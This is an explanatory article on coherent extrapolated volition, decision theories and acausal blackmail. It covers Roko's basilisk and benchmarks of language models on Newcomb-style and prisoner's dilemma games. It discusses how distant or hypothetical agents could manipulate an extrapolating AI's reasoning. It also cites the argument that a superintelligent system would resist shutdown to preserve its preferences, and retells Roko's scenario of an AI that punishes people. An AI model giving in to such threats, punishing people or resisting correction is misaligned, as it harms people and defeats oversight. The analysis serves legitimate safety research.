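# Acausal Blackmail and Pascal's Mugging During AI Value Extrapolation

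## What value extrapolation is and what reasoning it relies on

Value extrapolation means working out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better than they do now. Some researchers have proposed that a very capable AI should work this out and act on the answer, instead of pursuing goals its programmers wrote down. The AI would have to reason about people who do not exist and circumstances that never arise, and perhaps about other powerful agents it can never meet. The worry is that a distant agent, or merely a strange hypothesis, could distort this reasoning and change the AI's conclusion about what humans value. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence on either side is almost entirely theoretical argument.

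The obvious alternative is a list of values, and it looks unpromising. Human values seem too complex for anyone to program in directly, as Petersen argues in *Machines learning values* (2020). Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the difficulty a rough shape. Picture human values as a sum of a few hundred components. A programmer who transferred ten of them perfectly would have an AI that disregarded all the others, and that might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. (He did not think that human minds really run on such sums. The picture only shows how much a short list leaves out.)

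Even a complete list of values would lock in the moral opinions of whoever wrote it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of the ancient Greeks. If they had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, they would have had it pursue glorious deaths in battle, and a modern team has no guarantee that its descendants would think it had done better. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave the name "indirect normativity" to the general strategy of giving the AI a procedure for finding the right values. The rationale is that a superintelligence would do much of the necessary thinking better than its designers could.

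### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's essay contains the best-known procedure of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried in 2012 to define something similar mathematically. Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A. In another sense he wants B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called this second kind of want Fred's "volition".

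The boxes are an easy case because only one fact has to change. Suppose instead that Fred comes from remote islands where nobody has heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. He might also reach different conclusions depending on how those years went. The AI would combine its information about Fred's mind with its other information about the world to estimate what Fred would want after all this. Yudkowsky called the process that turns this information into an estimate a "dynamic" and admitted that its content was, for the moment, "something complicated".

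CEV applies the same idea to everyone. It is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if people had spent longer growing up together. The AI acts on those wishes only where they agree. Yudkowsky proposed judging how much to trust an extrapolation by its spread (how unpredictable the result is), its muddle (how much it contradicts itself) and its distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today). Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the overall extrapolation were too chaotic, the AI would stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

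Before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about agreement belonged to one possible outcome of CEV and perhaps not to its starting point, but he left both versions in. The starting point, which he called the initial dynamic, is only meant to find out what humanity would want an AI to be, after which the AI might rewrite itself entirely. CEV is also no longer a plan for the first powerful AI, if it ever was. The Arbital entry describes it as far too hard for a first attempt and suggests it as a target that people could agree on for a second one, after a more limited AI had dealt with the most urgent dangers. Objections to CEV therefore apply to a long-range ideal, but they also matter for nearer designs to the extent that those designs share the reasoning CEV depends on.

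### The AI and the people it models

Any such scheme involves two sets of reasoning, one by the extrapolating AI and one by the idealized reasoners. The AI carries out or estimates the extrapolation and acts on the result. The idealized reasoners are hypothetical, improved versions of everyone, including the Fred who has had his years of education, and the extrapolation is meant to identify their conclusions. The AI may simulate these reasoners in detail or only predict what they would conclude.

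It is important to distinguish the AI's own reasoning from that of the idealized people it models, because an error can start in either. An AI with excellent judgement might accurately report the conclusions of idealized reasoners who had convinced themselves of something terrible. Or the idealized reasoners might be sensible, but the AI might misjudge what they would conclude because it had false beliefs about its own situation. A safeguard that protects the AI's own choices does not, by itself, protect the reasoning of the people inside the extrapolation.

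The AI and the volition it extrapolates are not fully separate. In a 2004 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky objected to treating humanity's volition as something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy. He wrote that if the AI works correctly, the volition is the same function that makes decisions about the AI's internal code. On that view, a mistake by the idealized reasoners could become part of the AI.

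Idealized reasoners who know enough may well work out that someone is extrapolating them, and may then choose their conclusions for the effect they will have. The Arbital entry describes a version of CEV in which the extrapolated wishes of the AI's builders are used to approve or reject the extrapolated wishes of humanity. To guard against hypothetical people reacting to this check, the procedure deletes any worry they have about it and extrapolates them without that worry. Otherwise the prospect of the check could alter the result it was supposed to judge. Nobody has shown how to delete such a worry without damaging the rest of the person's thinking.

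### What the AI needs before it starts

"One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," Yudkowsky wrote. To ask humanity what it wants, the AI already needs a method that is precise enough to run and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. Bostrom's book breaks the designers' choices into four components. In outline, the list in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* is this:

| Component | What the designers have to settle |
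|---|---|
| Goal content | What the AI should pursue, and how it should interpret the description of that goal |
| Decision theory | Which rule should turn its beliefs and goals into choices |
| Epistemology | What probabilities it should start from, and what else it should assume about the world and its own place in it |
| Ratification | Whether humans should review its plans before they take effect, and how |

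Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an answer to the question of what goals an AI should have, but it leaves most other design questions open. Before the AI can begin extrapolating, it needs at least provisional versions of a prior, a way of weighing outcomes and a decision theory.

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that specifying a prior means saying which possible realities the agent considers and how much weight each gets. Ray Solomonoff's classic answer, from 1964, is a reasoner that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This reasoner sits outside the environment it predicts, but a real AI would be part of the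 world it models, and Soares and Fallenstein list the correct prior for that situation as an unsolved problem.

Choosing a prior may not be a neutral technical step, even when people who disagree accept the same one. The Arbital entry describes two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but could both accept an AI that starts from a preference for simple hypotheses and follows the evidence. The entry uses this as a model of how people with different values might agree on CEV. But the physicists' agreement would show only that neither expects the method to favour the other. A prior that is fair between them could still give weight to hypotheses that neither has thought of.

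The usual way of weighing outcomes is expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good or bad it is. It multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. Suppose that an AI is deciding whether to release a new drug. With probability 0.9 the drug works, which is worth 10, and with probability 0.1 it does serious harm, which is worth −50. The expected utility of releasing it is

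0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the AI releases the drug. If the probability of harm were 0.2, the sum would be 8 − 10 = −2, and the AI would withhold it. An outcome half as likely and twice as bad counts the same, because only the product of probability and utility matters. Yudkowsky noted in the same mailing-list post that the original case for the method was a mathematical result that any set of decisions that follow certain consistency rules can be summarized in this form. The result does not determine which utilities an agent should have, or whether they should stay within any limits.

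The same arithmetic reveals a flaw in a bargaining scheme that Bostrom suggested for combining people's wishes, in which a randomly chosen person would become dictator if negotiations failed. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if everyone else would create heaven, worth 1, the expected utility of the lottery for an ordinary person is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources of the future in exchange for doing no harm. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credited the point to Thomas Cederborg and accepted it as sufficient reason to reject a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably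 smart enough to implement CEV.

The remaining component is the decision theory, the rule that turns beliefs and preferences into choices. Expected utility does not fully specify this rule, because it requires working out what would happen after each available action, and Soares and Fallenstein show that this is difficult to define. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so comparing its options means evaluating hypothetical worlds in which it does things it will not in fact do, and there is more than one way to fill in the rest of those worlds. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected result. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news about the result. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, it chooses the policy that looks best from its prior and follows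 that policy whatever it observes. Under the closely related functional decision theory (FDT), it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

These decision theories can all use the same utilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents CDT and EDT as two versions of expected-utility maximization. Both compare acts across possible states of the world, but CDT requires that those states not depend causally on the act, while EDT requires that they not depend on it probabilistically. The two theories disagree when a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using CDT reasons that its move cannot cause the copy's move, so it defects. An agent using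 EDT treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. UDT also recommends cooperation, because both copies will follow whatever policy it selects.

This choice has practical consequences for an AI that other agents can predict. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a system using causal reasoning could be highly capable and otherwise aligned with human interests, yet still act in systematically undesirable ways. In an excerpt on decision theory, Christiano goes further. He hopes nobody thinks an AI should use causal decision theory, and says that even causal decision theorists would not recommend building one that does. His impression is that researchers broadly agree on something closer to the updateless approach. That agreement leaves a problem open, because the updateless approach still needs an account of what other agents would do if the AI's own program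 had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein regarded that account as missing in 2014.

### Where the reasoning is open to attack

The literature describes three ways value extrapolation could reach a wrong answer. First, the AI or the idealized reasoners might predict that a distant agent will do harm unless its demand is met, and give in even though they have never communicated with it. Second, the AI might come to believe that a simulator may be producing its evidence, and shift its conclusions towards what the simulator seems to want. Third, a hypothesis that is almost certainly false might involve a gain or loss so large that it determines the result of the whole expected-utility calculation.

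A predicted threat works mainly through the decision theory, a simulator through the prior, and a huge payoff through how outcomes are weighed. These routes can combine, since a threat from an agent that probably does not exist can still succeed if the threatened harm is large enough.

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary error in an AI system by shutting the system down and changing it. Soares and Fallenstein doubt this would work on a superintelligent system, because it could acquire new hardware, alter its software and create other agents to act for it, and would by default have an incentive to preserve its existing preferences. An AI that reached a wrong conclusion about human values might therefore act on it permanently.

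CEV's supporters reply that the procedure is supposed to catch its own mistakes. Yudkowsky intended the AI to replace itself with something people did want, or shut down in an orderly way, if their extrapolated wishes were against the whole arrangement. Bostrom likewise expected an imperfect superintelligence to repair itself gradually, but *Superintelligence* adds the condition that the AI's "fundamentals" be "sound". The prior and the decision theory are surely among the fundamentals. An AI that searched for errors using the faulty assumptions that produced them could easily find nothing wrong. Researchers disagree about whether an extrapolation could repair its own decision theory.

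The other possibility is an outside check, which Bostrom's fourth component, ratification, covers. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before anyone set the AI "irrevocably in motion" and would answer only yes or no. He was unsure whether this was wise. A judge from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been horrified by changes that most people now regard as progress, and the Arbital entry adds that programmers who can look at the result will be tempted to override it. More importantly here, a judge can stop an outcome that looks monstrous but might well approve one that a threat or a false hypothesis had altered less visibly.

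## How a threat can work between agents that never communicate

In ordinary blackmail, the blackmailer has to tell the victim what he wants and what he will do if he does not get it. In acausal blackmail there is no message, so each side has to work out the other's part by reasoning. Suppose a superintelligence is so far away that no signal can ever pass between it and Earth. It works out how an AI on Earth would respond to a threat. The AI, thinking about what other powerful agents there might be, works out that this one exists, what it wants, and what it will do if the AI refuses. If both are right, the AI knows everything a message would have contained.

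The threat has to concern something the AI cares about in the threatener's region. The threatener might create minds there and make them suffer, or run copies of the AI and mistreat them. It would refrain if the AI used some of its resources on Earth for the threatener's purposes. A distant agent would have very little to threaten an AI with if the AI were indifferent to everything beyond its reach.

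### The steps of a threat

The threatener first models the target AI to predict whether it would give in. It might run a copy of the AI's program or only reason about the program. It then decides whether to commit itself to doing harm if the AI refuses. It needs the commitment because, once the AI has refused, doing the harm would only leave the threatener worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats that could cause vast suffering, points out that a threatener using pure causal decision theory (CDT) might be unable to make such a commitment, in which case its targets could ignore it.

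The target then models the threatener, finds the commitment, and chooses whether to concede. The threatener never sees this choice, so it carries out or withholds the harm based on how it predicted the target would choose.

Invented numbers can illustrate when a threat benefits the threatener. If the AI concedes, it loses 10 units of utility and the threatener gains 10. If the threatener carries out the harm, the AI loses 50 and the threatener loses 1.

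| What happens | Result for the AI | Result for the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the AI concedes | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, the AI refuses, and the threatener does the harm | −50 | −1 |

If the AI concedes with probability p, the threat is worth this much to the threatener:

10p − 1 × (1 − p) = 11p − 1.

That is more than zero when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The threatener would therefore come out slightly ahead even if the AI refused nine times out of ten.

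The threshold is this low because the threatener would lose much less by carrying out the harm than it would gain from the concession. In the essay's example, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. By the same arithmetic, she needs a better than 1/3 chance that Bob will pay. If Bob is certain to retaliate by pressing a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, following through costs her $2,500 and she needs a chance of more than 5/7. The threshold also rises if predicting the target uses resources. If predicting the AI reduces the distant threatener's payoff by 2, whether or not the threat then works, the threshold in the first example rises from 1/11 to 3/11.

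Suppose the target AI uses CDT, the threatener has already committed itself, and the AI's answer will determine whether the harm occurs. The AI loses 10 by conceding and 50 by refusing, so it concedes. If it gives only probability r to the commitment being real, it concedes when 50r > 10, or r > 1/5. But a threatener that could have predicted a refusal would not have made the threat, because the threat would have been worth −1 to it. An AI that predictably refuses would then have lost nothing, while one that reasons sensibly about each threat as it comes loses 10.

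Refusing is not always safe, because a threatener that commits itself regardless of what it predicts will impose the loss of 50. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even in the extreme case where both agents can read each other's source code. The threatener might give up after seeing the target refuse, or the target might give in after seeing the threatener commit itself. Both outcomes seem about equally plausible, and each side has a reason to commit first.

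The calculation for CDT assumed that the AI's refusal would cause the harm. But when the agents have no contact, the threatener acts on its prediction, which nothing the AI does on Earth can change. An AI that uses CDT and is certain that it is on Earth should therefore ignore the threat. The threat can still work if the AI suspects that it is the model, running on the threatener's computers so that the threatener can see what it does, because the model's answer does cause what happens next. If the AI gives probability s to being the model, and would lose 10 by conceding whether or not it is, it concedes when its expected loss from refusing, 50s, is greater than 10, so the threshold for s is again 1/5.

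An AI using evidential decision theory (EDT) can be vulnerable even if it is sure that it is on Earth, because it treats its own refusal as evidence that the threatener has probably predicted a refusal. If a committed threatener predicts the AI correctly with probability a, the harm follows with probability a if the AI refuses and 1 − a if it concedes. Conceding therefore reduces the expected harm by 50 × (2a − 1), which is worth a concession of 10 if a is above 0.6. If the AI assigns only probability r to the threatener existing and being committed, the condition becomes r × (2a − 1) > 1/5. With r at 1/4, for example, the predictions would have to be more than 90% accurate.

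### Retro-blackmail

If an AI loses 10 every time it reasons its way into conceding, one might expect it to notice and rewrite itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines that expectation through stories about a wealthy AI that plays the stock market. Its opponent is a researcher who is known to be honest and can perfectly predict, from the AI's source code, how it will respond to a simple situation.

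In the simplest story, the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the AI at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and deploys the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay, so an AI that could be relied on to refuse would never face the threat. An AI using CDT pays, because by the time it has to choose, the virus is already out and $100 million is less than $150 million. An AI using EDT that has seen the virus deployed would make the same comparison.

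In the retro-blackmail problem, the researcher works from a copy of the AI's original source code. After the researcher takes the copy, but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will refuse. The researcher knows this and takes it into account. It seems obvious that the AI should rewrite itself, because the researcher would then see from the original code that the AI would make itself refuse, and would not deploy the virus.

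An AI using CDT does not rewrite itself to refuse payment. The researcher's prediction depends on how the copied code would behave, and nothing the AI does now can causally affect the copy. If the copy would rewrite itself, there will be no virus and the AI does not need to change. If the copy would not, there will be a virus, and an AI that had rewritten itself would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So rewriting itself never helps and sometimes hurts. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an AI certain its copy would not rewrite itself would pay $49 million to prevent anyone from rewriting it this way.

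An AI that uses CDT can partly repair itself. If it is about to face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma and can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives each program 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. After the copying it will not, because it now regards the two programs as separate. In general, an AI using CDT will prepare itself for problems of this kind that begin after it repairs itself. It will keep doing badly in those that began earlier, and anyone who has its old source code can put it in one.

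Soares and Fallenstein consider EDT unstable under self-modification for similar reasons, though it might handle the retro-blackmail case better. Before any virus appears, an AI using EDT could decide to rewrite itself because it would treat that decision as good news about what the copy would do. This is only what EDT seems to imply, and the rewrite would come too late for an AI that had already seen the virus. EDT's characteristic weakness appears in a different scenario, in which the researcher makes no threat.

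In that story, the AI believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and writes to ask the AI for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will not pay. The letter describes this rule but not which case applies. An AI using EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse receives the letter only when the scandal is real, and its expected loss is $0.6 million. An AI using CDT refuses here, because paying cannot affect whether there was a scandal.

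None of these stories is acausal blackmail, since the researcher writes letters and deploys software, but retro-blackmail is the closest to the distant case. A superintelligence with no causal connection to Earth is like someone who took the source code long ago, because nothing the AI does can affect the superintelligence's model of it. An AI that started out with CDT and came to suspect that it might be that model would therefore see no reason to make itself refuse. The hope that an extrapolating AI will repair its own foundations is weakest here. Soares and Fallenstein prefer to address the problem with updateless decision theory (UDT), under which the copy's choice would count as the AI's own.

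The researcher's perfect foresight makes the stories simpler, but they do not depend on it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the same difficulties arise with imperfect predictors, such as programmers who know their AI well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

### Telling a threat from a trade

An AI designed to refuse blackmail and accept honest trades would need to tell them apart reliably, but it may face exactly the same choice in both cases. Suppose a second distant agent has no interest in threatening anyone. Its ordinary activities are worth 1 to it and happen to destroy something worth 50 to the AI. It would stop in exchange for a concession worth 10. The AI again has to choose between losing 10 and losing 50, yet most people would call this a trade, because both agents are better off than they would be without the bargain.

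The two cases differ in what the other agent would have done without any prospect of a deal. The second agent would have destroyed the thing anyway, while the blackmailer would have done nothing, since doing the harm leaves it worse off by 1. Any definition of blackmail along these lines needs a baseline, an account of what would have happened without the threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes trade from extortion by comparing each with a "default option". In a trade, both agents change what they do in a way that leaves both better off than under the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless the other hands something over. The essay suggests that the default might be whatever an agent would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility, but describes the notion as vague. Taken literally, this would make blackmail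 the default for an agent surrounded by targets who give in, because making threats would maximize its utility. To avoid this, the definition has to exclude whatever the agent does to influence the target, but it is hard to say what that covers.

Another possible baseline is what the other agent would do if it knew that the AI could never respond. This baseline classifies the two distant agents correctly, because only the second would still do the harm. But an agent might deliberately change its preferences so that it enjoys the harm. It would then be classified as an honest trader, even though it changed itself only to extract a concession. To detect this, the AI would need to know the agent's history as well as its current preferences, and it cannot contact the agent to ask.

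Hard bargaining is even harder to classify as a threat or not. Suppose two agents can gain a total of 20 by cooperating, and one commits to taking 19 or walking away. If the baseline is no cooperation, the other agent gains 1 by accepting, so the offer is harsh but not a threat. If the baseline is an equal split, the same offer leaves the other agent 9 worse off, and the threat to walk away begins to look like extortion. The choice of baseline doesn't change how the commitment works or the incentive to make more demands of anyone who gives in.

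The choice of baseline can determine whether a threat gives an agent bargaining power. In Bostrom's random-dictator scheme, the baseline was the lottery, so a small minority could demand concessions in exchange for promising not to create a hell. A baseline that excluded such threats would have removed that leverage. But deciding what the world without threats looks like is partly a moral question, and an extrapolating AI might need the answer before it had finished working out what people value.

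*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that people condemn extortion but accept retaliation mainly for practical reasons. The average agent is worse off where extortion is possible, but may be better off where wrongdoers can expect punishment. Under the default-option definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency would count as extortion if a pure egoist would not have helped, yet most people have reason to support such a law. Judging by the effect on the average agent makes sense for a general practice, but it is much less useful to an AI that has to classify one offer from an agent it has never met.

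### Reasons to doubt that such threats arise

The most basic objection is that the AI cannot know which distant agents exist or what they want. Without contact, its only evidence about them is what general theories of the universe imply. Sending a hint would count as contact, so an AI that received one would be dealing with something that could reach it, most likely a simulator. The threatener also has no motive to threaten an AI that cannot work out its demands, because the AI cannot deliberately concede, so p is close to zero and the threat is worth −1.

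The usual reply is that the AI need not identify one particular agent. It could reason about what kinds of powerful agents are likely to exist, as it would about any other unobserved population, and give each possible demand a probability. A very capable AI might do this much better than people can. In the worked example, though, the AI concedes only if the probability of a committed threatener is above 1/5, and it is hard to see how reasoning about unobservable regions could justify a probability that high for any specific demand. The reply becomes more worrying if the threatened harm is far larger than 50, because the required probability falls in proportion.

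Even if there are many threateners, their demands may cancel, because for every distant agent that wants the AI to do something, there may be another that wants the opposite and threatens just as much. Suppose the AI gives probability 0.30 to an agent that will destroy 50 units of value unless it takes some action, and 0.25 to an agent that will destroy the same amount if it does. Taking the action loses the AI 10 units and reduces the expected harm by only 50 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 2.5, so the AI should not take it. The action would be worth taking only if the first probability exceeded the second by more than 0.2.

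One objection to this argument is that the AI can now expect some agent to harm it whatever it does. That is true, but if the threats balance, they give the AI no reason to change its behaviour, which is what the threateners wanted it to do. A better objection is that nothing guarantees the balance. A prior that favours simple hypotheses will give opposite demands equal weight only if they happen to be equally simple, and some goals may be more common than their opposites among agents that become powerful. The AI should therefore consider the whole range of possible demands before it responds to one, but it can't assume that they cancel out.

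A third doubt is whether the threatener can predict a complicated AI, and whether the AI can understand the threatener well enough to identify a commitment. The threatener's task is easier than it sounds, since it only needs a better than 1/11 chance of success, plus enough to make up for the resources it spends on modelling. The AI's task is harder. If it cannot tell a real commitment from a bluff, the threatener has no reason to do more than bluff, and the AI has little reason to believe the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that being the worse predictor can be an advantage, because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments but not the other way round. On that argument, an AI facing a distant superintelligence would do well to commit itself to refusing, and the superintelligence would see that it had. In reply, a threatener might make itself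 simple enough to understand, or the AI might reason about threateners as a class without modelling any of them closely.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems relevant to whether acausal trade is feasible, argued in 2023 that the usual stories about it are misleading. In these stories (such as the notorious Roko's basilisk, about an AI that punishes people for not helping to create it), two parties simulate each other, and each simulation contains another simulation. Critch objects that this is a very inefficient way to reach an agreement. Two civilizations could instead write arguments or proofs about each other, which don't have to contain endless copies of themselves. He cites Payor's lemma, a result in logic with a proof of about six lines. If one can prove that □(□x → x) implies x, where □x means "x is provable", then one can prove x itself. Critch uses the lemma to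 argue that people can reflect on whether a norm would survive everyone's reflection and reach an answer without an infinite regress.

He also thinks one-to-one deals are the wrong focus. A civilization would do better to ask what distant civilizations in general would approve of, since many of them might reward it at the same time, and it could refuse kinds of trade that it thought nobody should engage in. He expects the widespread norms to be fairly ordinary ones about consent and respect for boundaries, such as not invading another civilization's surroundings without its agreement. If he is right, an AI that thought carefully about distant agents would mostly find reasons to behave decently. He does not claim that AI systems would discover these norms automatically or obey them.

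*Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion leaves the parties worse off overall, so agents who do not know whether they will be threateners or targets have reason to oppose it. An agent might also refrain from threats because it regards its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do to it. But the essay adds that opposing extortion is a public good, so each agent is tempted to leave the effort to others. An agent confident that it will only ever be the threatener also has no such reason to oppose extortion.

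Another weakness in Critch's argument is that the distant agents might be largely AI systems that other civilizations built by accident and that share none of their makers' norms. And if proofs take less computation than simulations, that also makes it easier for blackmailers to make threats. Critch gives a plausible account of what distant agents might agree on, but nobody has shown that the agreement would hold, or that it would bind the agents most inclined to make threats.

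Together, these doubts make it unlikely that an AI with sensible beliefs would find any single distant threat worth responding to. They protect an AI with a badly chosen prior less, because most of them depend on the AI assigning reasonable probabilities to agents it can never observe.

### What researchers have measured in language models

Some evidence exists on how current AI systems reason about prediction and copying, but it comes from puzzles and simple games. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions modelled on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would leave the transparent one. An agent using CDT takes both boxes because the money is already in place. An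 agent using EDT takes only the opaque box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the $1 million.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post that revisits the question with models from early 2026, reports that in the 2024 study, models that were better at decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were models that were better in general. The post also mentions an informal check from June 2025 in which every model took one box.

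The questions now form a benchmark called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says it contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of that group correctly. The best models can evidently identify what the various decision theories recommend, at least in multiple-choice questions.

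It is harder to establish which decision theory the models favour. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 also found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again includes a decision-theory evaluation. But some of the attitude questions are poor guides to attitude. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 results, discusses a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, though someone who rejected CDT might easily say the same.

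The label "EDT" also hides a distinction that matters a great deal for blackmail. Agents using EDT and UDT both take one box, but in the scandal story the EDT agent pays $100 million and the UDT agent should refuse. A model that reliably takes one box could be using either theory.

Experiments with games give somewhat more direct evidence of behaviour. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after telling each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never above that, and the older GPT-4o chose more or less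 at random. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain and seldom about the common good, so they seem to have cooperated largely because they believed the other player's choice would match theirs.

The models were much worse at judging whether that belief was justified. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, recognised it as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the meaningless score was 100%. Acausal threats depend on the target believing that someone else's prediction is tied to its own choice, and a model that accepts coin tosses as evidence of such a tie might accept other bad evidence for it.

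Training could also change how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma. A method that pits the model's attempts against each other and reinforces those with above-average scores would reinforce defection. The model might then come to reason more as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends.

None of the games in Kundu and colleagues' study involves a threat, and a model's answers to puzzles do not show how it would act if threatened. A puzzle's writer states that the predictor exists, that it is reliable and what it will do. A model facing a supposed threat from a distant agent would have to judge all of that for itself, with something at stake, and perhaps during a long task unrelated to decision theory.

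## How a threat could distort what the extrapolation concludes

In the best-known argument connecting acausal threats with value extrapolation, the extrapolating AI makes the threat. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, the community blog Yudkowsky founded. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger. A threat against the extrapolating AI is the more serious problem for this kind of design, but Roko's version came first and shows how much an acausal threat requires.

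### Roko's basilisk

Suppose someone eventually builds a powerful AI that acts on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It would prevent a great deal of harm, so by its own standards it would be better if it had existed sooner. It cannot change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* quotes the central passage of the original post, in which Roko suggested that the AI might have committed itself to "punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but did not give their entire disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would arrive earlier. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they had a better chance of predicting its behavior.

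The AI's decision theory determines whether it would have any reason to carry out the punishment. Call the earlier person Alice and the later AI Bob, and suppose that Alice knows Bob's source code. If Bob uses causal decision theory (CDT), he will see no point in punishing a decision that Alice has already made, and Alice can tell this from his code. Roko had in mind agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT) or its predecessor, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. If Bob uses one of these theories, he might treat Alice's accurate model of him as a copy of himself, whose output matches his own choice. If Alice gives in because she predicts that he would punish her for refusing, a policy of punishing seems to benefit him.

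Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. One commenter objected that threats of torture would make people storm the offices of Yudkowsky's institute, not send it money. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" and wanted to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out negative incentives against people reducing existential risks. Later retellings often presented the argument as an appeal for donations. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a 2015 post, points out that sites repeating this version never cite anyone who used the argument that way. It adds that other LessWrong users rejected the argument both as a reason to oppose AI safety work and as a reason to support it.

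Commenters objected that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people, as with the Bob who uses CDT. Other decision theories might still give it a reason to follow through, but only if its targets could tell a real commitment from a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he understood, nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Nobody can inspect the code of an AI that does not exist, and an AI gains nothing by threatening people who ignore it, so a reader has no reason to act on Roko's argument.

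Yudkowsky also objected that an AI that tortured people would not be doing what people want. The objection seems right about Roko's scenario, but it does not rule out every threat. A commenter in a later discussion asked whether people would want an AI to blackmail Alice for a dollar if that would save Bob from suffering, and the answer is less obvious.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He later explained that he had objected to spreading a potentially harmful idea and had not thought Roko was right. The ban drew attention to the argument and led outsiders to assume that LessWrong users believed it.

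### Christiano's formal definition

When the extrapolating AI is the target, the damage a threat can do depends on where the AI gets its goal. Yudkowsky's account of CEV leaves too much open to trace the damage exactly. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) is more precise. He thought it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

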